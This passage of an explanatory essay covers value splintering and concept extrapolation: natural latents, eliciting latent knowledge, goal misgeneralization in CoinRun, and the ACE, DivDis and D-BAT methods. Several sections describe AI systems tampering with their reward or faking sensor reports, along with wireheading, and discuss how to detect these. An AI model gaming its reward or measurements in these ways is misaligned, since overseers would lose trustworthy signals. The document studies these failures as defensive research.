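The agent could settle such cases by asking the programmers, but it would need to know who they are. If its instructions define them as certain arrangements of basic atoms, the new model doesn't contain them either.

The commenter who suggested relearning "programmer" thinks the puzzle comes partly from the choice of example. Diamond looks so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which he says nobody would do for a realistic goal. He accepts that getting an agent to care about the real world is a genuine problem. His criticism seems fair when applied to AIXI-atomic, but the question about carbon-14 would arise however the agent had learned what diamond is.

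### Rescuing a value after a discovery

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule. If something we value turns out to be made of parts in a certain arrangement, we should value that arrangement of parts as much as we valued the whole. The example is an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under the rule, its members should conclude that warmth exists and that they now know what it is made of, rather than despair that "real" warmth does not exist.

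This is a recommendation about values, which physics cannot establish. A creature that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that valued the motion of particles. Arbital's argument is instead meant for people who have not yet decided, and it relies on what they would have valued if they had always known the truth. Someone who grew up knowing what heat is would presumably still prefer a warm summer to a cold one.

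The rule also covers beliefs that rest on a mistake. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had come to value that fluid. Looking for the most similar thing in modern physics might lead it to value electricity. Arbital suggests going back to the earlier feeling about warmth and attaching that to the new theory, but leaves open how far back to go. For example, a moral theory of private property may not depend on any false belief about physics, so someone who holds it could keep the whole theory after learning that property consists of atoms.

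Arbital acknowledges that rescue is harder if the species had treated the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fire as one valuable thing. A chili at room temperature has no more disordered motion than a cucumber, so the species has to decide whether the burning taste still counts. Even the simple example is ambiguous, because heat and temperature both describe the motion of particles, and "value what heat is made of" does not specify which one to value. The default rule is sensible advice against abandoning a value too soon, but it gives an answer only when the old concept has a unique successor.

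### Concepts that different models have to share

A concept would be safer to use in a goal if every good model had to contain some version of it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions that guarantee this in certain cases. They study *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly.

Suppose that Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They make identical predictions about these observations, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable, Λ, is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

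- *Mediation:* once we know Λ, learning about X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy:* either part is enough to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature is a good example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact positions and speeds of the particles in two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium. Either one is enough to estimate the temperature of the whole gas very precisely. Once the temperature is known, one provides almost no further information about the other.

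If Λ is natural and Bob's latent variable also meets the mediation condition, then Bob's variable must determine Λ. Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two quantities can be both equal and independent only if neither can vary. Bob's variable must therefore fix the value of Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob is free to use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because each trivially explains everything the two share. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, which is the redundancy condition.

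The theorem allows some error in both conditions. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The majority side in one batch usually predicts the majority side in the other, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

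A concept that is natural for certain observations cannot splinter if the new model makes the same predictions about those observations and fully explains how they are related. Any two natural latent variables for the same observations determine each other, so they are the same concept. Wentworth and Lorell hope scientists could use this to check whether their concepts will survive in later theories.

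### What natural latents leave open

The condition about predictions is easy to overlook. On the factory's original belt, let X₁ be the color and surface that the day inspector records, and X₂ the shape and glow that the night inspector records. Either record determines whether an object is a rube, and once we know that it is, neither record adds any information. "Rube" is therefore an exact natural latent variable for the original belt, but it still splintered when the furred cubes arrived. The guarantee covers only the old observations, where "red" and "smooth" are the same variable.

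We can apply the conditions again after five red, furred, dark cubes join the 100 rubes and 100 bleggs. The night inspector cannot distinguish these cubes from rubes. The only distinction both inspectors can make groups the furred cubes with the rubes, and it meets both conditions exactly. This looks like a principled reason to call the furred cubes rubes.

But the answer depends on how we divide the observations. If X₁ is the surface alone and X₂ is everything else, no exact natural latent variable exists. "Red" and "smooth" are then approximations with the same error, 0.14 bits, and they differ only on the five cubes in question. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on a division, which may be reasonable for two regions of a gas but is much harder to justify for the features of a concept.

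The error also depends on how common the new cases are. With 100 furred cubes instead of five, it rises from 0.14 to 0.67 bits. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) uses this kind of variation to examine what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car. If observations mix several situations, and a latent variable stays approximately natural however the proportions change, it is approximately natural in each situation separately. A concept that passed this test for old and new cases together would be a stronger candidate than one that looked natural only because the new cases were rare.

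The 2025 theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but it also requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) argues that natural latents are not robust when those predictions agree only approximately. This matters for splintering because a refined model usually makes slightly different predictions from the old one.

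Many value concepts fail one or both conditions, even in familiar cases. Knowing that someone is healthy is not enough to tell whether they are happy, so happiness is not redundant across health and friendship. It also does not mediate between them, because even among equally happy people, those with more money may have both better health and more time for friends.

Larger sets of observations help. Let X₁ be everything about a person's life in March and X₂ everything about it in April. We might be able to tell fairly well from either month whether the person is generally happy. Happiness alone doesn't explain everything the months have in common, such as the person's height and job. But the short proof used only the redundancy of Λ, so any model that explains how the two months are related must also determine happiness, at least approximately. Value concepts may therefore pass the redundancy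 part of the test, which is the part that matters for translation.

The same argument applies to everything that lasts from March to April, including mood, friendship and freedom. A new model will determine all of them, and the theorem does not identify which one people meant by "happiness". If a pleasure drug separates mood from friendship, both will still be available in the model, and someone will have to choose between them. Natural latents could make the candidates easier to find, which would be progress for a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

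### Could a safe procedure settle every case?

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, treats matching human concepts to a learned model as a crucial part of getting AI systems to reveal what they know. In one example, a vault protects a diamond using machinery too complicated for people to follow. An AI system predicts what the cameras will show. People want a second program, the *reporter*, to read the first system's internal calculations and answer whether the diamond is really in the vault.

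In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Flint, Shimi and Miles argue that an automatic procedure for finding such a reporter is unlikely to exist. Suppose people can judge every plan that uses only one of the vault's machines, and they correctly label some of these easy cases. The procedure must then produce a reporter that is safe, meaning it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and helpful, meaning it correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

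We can add the newly settled cases to the easy set and run the procedure again. Because every "yes" is certain to be true, the larger set is as reliable as the original. If each round adds something, repeating the procedure might eventually find every case whose true answer is "yes", leaving only cases whose answer is "no". A few labels about simple plans would then have settled what counts as "the diamond is in the vault" in situations nobody had imagined. Flint and colleagues think this would require knowledge of what people value about diamonds, which the labels did not contain. They conclude that no procedure can make both promises, though they say they have not proved it.

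The step from "at least one more case" to "every case" is weak. Another of their examples is a program that decides whether essays in Hungarian are about astrology, starting with short essays in simple words. A commenter proposed a procedure that only learns to ignore blank spaces at the end of an essay. Each round handles essays with one more space, so it always makes progress, but it never learns to judge an essay with harder words. Flint accepted the point and suggested requiring each round to handle some percentage of the remaining cases. At 10% per round, fewer than 1% would remain after 44 rounds.

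The argument also assumes that people can always train another prediction system whose calculations contain what the next reporter needs. A procedure is guaranteed to be helpful only when such a system is available, so it could meet that guarantee every time and still stop early because nobody can find one. Flint and colleagues say it would be surprising to reach such a limit, but they don't prove that none exists.

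Perfect safety is an even stronger assumption. If each round has a 1% chance of adding a false "yes", independently of the others, the chance of no mistakes in 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Flint suggested training several reporters and accepting a "yes" only when they all agree. This works if their mistakes are independent. But if the true answer is "yes" only for numbers up to 0.50, and every reporter also says "yes" between 0.50 and 0.51, requiring agreement won't remove the error, however many reporters there are.

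Other commenters objected that repetition cannot create information. If two possible meanings of a question fit all the original labels but disagree about a new case, a reporter that must never be wrong cannot answer "yes" to that case. Flint replied that this reasoning would also rule out ordinary machine learning, which learns to tell cats from dogs despite the same ambiguity. But ordinary learning is allowed to make mistakes, so the objection holds for the perfect safety that the argument assumes. Flint agreed that repeated rounds could only work out what the original labels already implied, and it remains an open question how much that is.

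The most promising reply is that not every case needs an answer. If a plan takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it molecule by molecule, the reporter can flag the question as ambiguous, and the system can then choose a different plan that clearly leaves the diamond in place. The process would stop where the cases stop being clear, which is not an absurd outcome.

Flint answered that recognizing the edge also requires knowledge of people's values. He imagined robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ would look perfect, but the dog would starve because its reversed molecules could not use ordinary food. Mirroring a diamond, by contrast, would not take away anything its owner cares about. A system that has only the labels "healthy" and "in the vault" may be unable to tell that the same change matters for the dog but not for the diamond.

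One commenter thought that many cases are too complicated for people to label but are not ambiguous. For example, a plan may use hundreds of machines and still leave the diamond untouched on its stand. If most cases where people need help are like this, a procedure could be very useful even if it can't identify exactly where the concept of "diamond" becomes ill-defined. The mirrored dog example shows only that the procedure needs some other protection near that boundary, such as asking people or avoiding the plan.

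## Detecting a split and choosing among the candidates

Armstrong proposes that the AI system itself do much of this work. It should notice when features that used to occur together have separated, and work out several new versions of the concept that fit the old data. It should then ask people which version they meant, or act in a way that is acceptable under all of them.

Franklin and colleagues mention a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. Its programmers could have said at once which of the two they wanted to detect, but they were never given the choice. Armstrong told AXRP that getting the right successor among the candidates may be harder than choosing it, and that most machine learning methods produce only one candidate.

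### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the far right during training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to separate two kinds of failure. An agent may lose its ability to play if someone changes the contrast of the screen. If someone moves the coin, the agent can still play well but heads for the wrong place.

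Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues at Aligned AI tried the whole remedy on this problem in *CoinRun* (2023). They trained an ordinary agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent usually got the coin, but apparently by accident, since a crude program that ignored the screen and cycled through three rightward moves did almost as well. In one level the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin to its left.

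Their other agents used ACE, short for "algorithm for concept extrapolation". ACE explored 50 of the changed levels for 50 steps each, without rewards, and compared the images with those from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the coin one. That agent then practiced for 100,000 steps on the changed levels, using its own estimate of the reward.

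| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement, because the lead over the crude program grew from 3.63 to 16.20 percentage points. But the number of coins rose by only about a fifth, and the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They also say ACE solves the problem without new reward information, but the best agent needed a person's answer.

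The comparison is also weakened because the best agent practiced on the changed levels and the ordinary agent did not. A fairer test would give an agent the same practice with "reach the right" as its goal. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since it was very short compared with the original training and the ACE agent went back for a coin that the ordinary agent ignored.

ACE was proprietary at the time, so outsiders could not easily check it. Fortune (2023) reported that Aligned AI had a patent pending and had recently raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million, so the company had a financial interest in the result.

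### Training classifiers to disagree

Aligned AI also published HappyFaces, a set of images described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" printed on it. In the labeled images the word always matches the expression. The unlabeled images include all four combinations, and the task is to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words. Armstrong described this as a toy version of the problem of a system learning to tamper with its reward, for example by printing "HAPPY" on an unsmiling face.

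Training several classifiers separately often doesn't produce different candidates, because the classifiers tend to learn similar solutions when one feature is much easier to learn (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, 2025). Lee, Yao and Finn had already developed a way around this, independently of Aligned AI, in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2023). Their method, DivDis, trains several classifiers to give the right answers on the labeled data and statistically independent answers on the unlabeled data, then uses a few extra labels to identify the best classifier. D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), pushes the classifiers to disagree about every new example.

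These methods make different assumptions about the fraction of examples on which the features conflict, which Daniels and colleagues call the *mix rate*. Suppose that, of 100 unlabeled faces, 45 are smiling with "HAPPY" written on them, 45 are unsmiling with "SAD", five are smiling with "SAD", and five are unsmiling with "HAPPY". The mix rate is 10%, so a perfect expression classifier and a perfect word classifier agree on 90 faces.

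D-BAT penalizes this perfect pair for each of those 90 agreements. DivDis penalizes it too, because each classifier's answers still predict the other's well. The two sets of answers share 0.53 bits of information, and the penalty disappears only when they share none. With equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces, and of "HAPPY" and "SAD", that happens only at a mix rate of exactly 50%.

The published version of ACE requires disagreement on only some of the new examples. The user sets a minimum mix rate, say 10%. ACE then finds the five faces it rates most likely to be smiling with the word "SAD", and the five most likely to be unsmiling with the word "HAPPY". It trains the classifiers to disagree confidently about those ten and ignores the rest. The perfect pair now gets no penalty, even if the real mix rate is higher than 10%. But if the minimum is too high, say 50%, ACE looks for 50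 mismatched faces when only ten exist, and trains the classifiers on at least 40 wrong answers.

### How well the methods work

Daniels and colleagues tested the three methods on six datasets in which two features always coincide in the labeled examples. ACE did best when the minimum was correct and fairly close to the real mix rate. The researchers also used the original Waterbirds dataset, which contains pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water. Some of its labeled pictures have mismatched birds and backgrounds, so the correlation is strong but incomplete. The last column of the table gives each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

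| Method | Type of bird | Background | Type of bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, 10% minimum | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, 50% minimum | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

With a 50% minimum, ACE was about as good as DivDis at identifying birds and much better at identifying backgrounds. With a 10% minimum, it was only slightly better than ordinary training on the worst combination. The choice of minimum therefore mattered more than whether ACE or DivDis was used. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the error on held-out data increases sharply. This method gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on photographs, but they used the right answers to choose the exact threshold.

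Aligned AI partly funded this work, and Armstrong and Gorman are among its authors. But unlike the CoinRun paper, it explains the method and includes a test on which ACE did not perform best. That test concerned *measurement tampering*, which resembles the diamond-in-the-vault problem. A language model learns to predict whether several sensors will report a good outcome. On trusted examples the sensors are always right, so "the sensors report success" and "the outcome is good" coincide. On untrusted examples, some of the reported successes are fake.

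The best detector learned from cases in which the sensors contradicted each other. It scored 0.985 on a task about a diamond and 0.961 on a task about generated stories, where 1 means perfect separation of real successes from fake ones and 0.5 means guessing. ACE came within 0.01 of the best detector on the diamond task. On the stories it did worse than the best detector but clearly better than the simpler methods. ACE did not use the untrusted sensor readings, so it could be valuable if a system tampered with the sensors so skillfully that they never contradicted each other. The language models had only 350 million and 1 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about current frontier systems.

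In this test, Daniels and colleagues knew that tampering occurs only when the real outcome is bad. "No" was therefore the right answer whenever the two classifiers disagreed, and nobody had to choose between the candidates. The faces and coin examples have no such rule for settling disagreements.

Independent work gives further reasons for caution. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that the best learning algorithm depends on the unlabeled data, that the second-best choice can reduce accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that producing more candidates did not solve the problem. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* that training models to disagree on new examples takes a lot of computing power.

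### Splits that a system cannot detect

On AXRP, Armstrong described an even simpler task, *double MNIST*, which uses images of one handwritten digit above another. In the labeled images, the digits are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. A computer could instead use the left curve of the upper zero, the right curve of the lower one, or any of hundreds of other fragments, because each predicts the label.

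The unlabeled images determine which of these features are worth separating. If they include a zero above a one, it is useful to separate the upper digit from the lower digit, and if they include digits whose left half comes from a zero and whose right half comes from a one, it is useful to separate left from right. This agrees with the formal definition, under which two rules compete only if they disagree about something that can happen. It also means that the method can't separate the features until conflicting cases appear in the data or in the system's model of what could happen.

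Disagreement between classifiers can also be used only to detect a split. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes classifiers that stay correct on old data while disagreeing with the original classifier as much as possible on new data. If they can disagree much more often on the new data than on fresh examples of the old kind, the old labels no longer determine how to classify the new cases.

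All these methods can find only splits that the system's features can represent. A factory machine that records only the outside of each object cannot have "count the objects with palladium" among its candidates, so it will treat red cubes full of vanadium as ordinary rubes. If the machine later gets a scanner and the factory has kept the original objects, it can scan them and discover that every rube contained palladium, though too late for any cubes it has already sorted. Armstrong regards this kind of discovery as a strength of his approach, because neither the people nor the machine had considered the metal during training.

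Detecting tampering has the same limit. A system can detect when an object's color stops matching the camera's report of it if the system represents both, but not if it represents only the report.

Researchers can look for the missing features inside a system, but correlated concepts are hard to separate. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested how well several methods recover known concepts from a model's internal features. Two methods worked consistently until the correlation between concepts reached 0.5, then got worse. A third worked even when the concepts were perfectly correlated, which is the important case for splintering, but the researchers already knew which concepts they were looking for. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting misleading correlations a significant challenge and says that one popular technique often fails on unfamiliar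 data.

Holtman warned Armstrong that no measure of uncertainty will catch every dangerous situation in advance. Armstrong replied that he thinks of detection as a matter of degree. That is reasonable for a sorting machine, but when a system could do irreversible damage, one missed split matters more than the many it detects.

### Asking people

Once a system has its candidates, asking can be cheap. *Diversify and Disambiguate* includes a formula for how many randomly chosen labels are enough to identify the best of N candidates:

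m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ².

δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong candidate, and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best candidate and the next best. For two candidates and a 5% chance of a mistake, 36 labels are enough if half of the faces are mismatched (Δ = 0.5). If only a tenth are mismatched (Δ = 0.1), the number rises to 877. Most of those labels would be wasted on faces about which the candidates agree. If the system shows a mismatched face instead, one answer is enough, provided the person is reliable and one of the candidates is correct.

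Armstrong nevertheless told AXRP that asking is a stopgap for current systems and "ultimately not going to work". People cannot report an undefined preference, and they may not understand the question. One reader of Armstrong's work pointed out that an image classifier can display two pictures, but an advanced system may need to ask about two abstract concepts without human names. Fortune reported Armstrong's hope that a language model might eventually put such goals into words.

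The reader considered a similar solution, in which the system uses its own intelligence to work out how to ask. This works only if the system already wants to learn what people really want, so its questions cannot serve as an independent check on whether it has that motive.

### Acting on several candidates at once

A system can also try to satisfy several candidates at once. Suppose it cannot tell whether people wanted happy people or videos of happy people. It has 100 units of resources. Making a video takes 1 unit, and making a person happy takes 10.

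| Rule for combining the candidates | Happy people | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the sum of the two numbers | 0 | 100 |
| Maximize the sum of their logarithms | 5 | 50 |
| Maximize the smaller number | 9 | 10 |

The plain sum leaves people out entirely because videos are easier to make. Logarithms build in diminishing returns, so going from 5 happy people to 10 raises the score as much as going from 50 videos to 100. Armstrong suggests this rule as an example of a cautious combination. He notes that an earlier method, Inverse Reward Design, is even more cautious and maximizes the lowest score that any candidate gives.

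A drawback of maximizing the smaller number is that the result depends on the units. If someone counted the videos in packs of ten, the system would make five people happy instead of nine. The logarithm rule would give the same result as before, because changing the units adds the same amount to every plan's score.

Even so, the logarithm rule spends half of the resources on videos that nobody wanted. The waste grows with the number of candidates. If 1,000 equally weighted candidates each need separate resources, the right one gets only 0.1% of the total. Cautious combination therefore works best when there are few candidates or when one plan satisfies several of them. In CoinRun, for example, an agent can often collect the coin while moving to the right. There, an agent that averaged the candidates improved on ordinary training by half as much as the agent with a human answer did.

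A system could also use splintering to decide when to be cautious. Armstrong complains that many cautious designs have a setting for caution but no good way to choose its value. He would make a system more careful when its reward function acquires several natural refactorings, and very careful when it acquires many.

Some candidates cannot be combined into an acceptable compromise. Armstrong told AXRP that a goal of making paperclips combines easily with human flourishing, because a world can have more of both, but a goal of causing suffering does not. He called cautious combination "more a placeholder than a full method".

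### Rival extensions that never run out

Filan's objection about the Bitcoin blockchain builds on this weakness. The rule "want a high bank balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then a low one" has a different version for every length, so there are endlessly many rival rules. Once the blockchain reaches the chosen length, the rule is the exact opposite of always wanting a high balance, so cautiously combining the two leaves no goal to pursue.

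Armstrong replied that a real preference of this kind would leave traces, such as plans to withdraw the money. Without such traces, he would set the strange rule aside, as people do with "grue". He also argued that strange rules tend to cancel out, because for every rule in which a person suddenly stops caring about something, there is another in which they suddenly care twice as much.

Cancellation preserves the person's present concern only when the candidates' departures from it sum to zero, and averaging cannot show that they do. If the present concern is +1 and the candidates for the future are 0, 1 and 2, the average is 1 and nothing changes. If the candidates are +1 and −1, or −2, −1, 1 and 2, the average is 0 and the system stops giving any weight to the balance, which is the result Filan was worried about. When Filan pressed him, Armstrong compared the difficulty to the problem of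 induction and agreed that the candidates need some prior weighting.

Weights do answer the part of the objection about the number of rival rules, because even endlessly many rivals have little effect on the average if their total weight is small. Suppose the unchanged rule has a weight of 0.9, and all the rules that will ever reverse it share the remaining 0.1. Then the average can never fall below 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, however long the blockchain gets.

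Relevance is harder to handle. Filan contrasted a longer blockchain with a change that switches off everyone's consciousness. Both introduce new features, and the simplest rule in each case is to keep valuing whatever seemed valuable before. That rule is right for the blockchain, but a system that kept valuing smiling faces and healthy bodies would rate a world where nobody felt anything as no worse than before. A general preference for simple rules that never reverse would treat the two changes alike. Armstrong acknowledged that "we're using our human judgment" to tell them apart.

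Armstrong proposes building that judgment into the process. A system could learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about how their values should behave. Few people, for example, would say they want their values to reverse when the blockchain grows. Programmers can also add judgments by hand, sometimes without realizing it. Someone who writes a filter that treats numbered lists as likely clickbait is making a value judgment about what is worth reading. Armstrong would like to add a formula that rules out *wireheading*, in which a system takes control of the measurement of its own reward. He gave about 40% odds that an adequate formula exists.

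So Armstrong's reply relies on human judgments of relevance, but it isn't necessarily circular. People have said a great deal about consciousness in discussing anesthesia, dementia and death, and almost nothing that ties their values to the length of a blockchain. A system could learn this difference before it encounters either case. The reply is much weaker for features that nobody has discussed, because people may not have mentioned a feature either because it doesn't matter or because it has never varied and they had no reason to mention it.

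### Staying close to familiar situations

Armstrong has a separate proposal for features that never varied. If a system learns to tell happy people from sad people, neither group includes robots, so nothing in its training discourages it from replacing everyone with smiling robots. He therefore suggests a *feature-preserving* reward, which uses the model's own probabilities, Q, to favor situations that resemble the training environment:

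(max R − R) · log Q,

where max R is the highest reward in the training environment.

As printed, the formula does not do this. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the formula normally gives a penalty. But the factor (max R − R) is zero whenever R reaches its maximum, so the penalty disappears however unusual the situation is. If the system later pushes R above the old maximum, the factor becomes negative and the formula rewards unusual situations.

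The table below uses invented numbers to compare it with a simpler formula, R + α·log Q. Armstrong mentions adding a multiple of a penalty to R as an alternative. Logarithms are natural, with max R = 1 and α = 0.03.

| Situation | R | Q | (max R − R)·ln Q | R + 0.03·ln Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad people | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.08 | 0.06 |
| Contented people | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| Very happy people | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.86 |
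| Smiling robots | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 0.38 |
| More smiling robots | 1.2 | 10⁻⁹ | +4.14 | 0.58 |

The printed formula ranks smiling robots level with very happy people and above contented ones, and gives the larger group of robots the highest score. The formula R + α·log Q puts very happy people first and both groups of robots below contented people. This order depends on α. With α = 0.1, the system would prefer contented people to very happy ones, and with α = 0.01 it would prefer smiling robots to contented people. Even with α = 0.03, the robots would come first if there were enough of them to raise R to 1.5, so the reward also needs an upper limit.

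Armstrong expected the feature-preserving reward to be too restrictive. If the model includes the date, everything after training ends is unusual, and people who differ from those in the training data would also lower the score. He suggested adding robots to the training data as negative examples and naming features that the system may change freely. For example, the designers of a medical AI trained on healthy people could allow digestion to vary independently of brain activity so that the system concentrates on the brain, but they would have to know in advance that the brain matters more.
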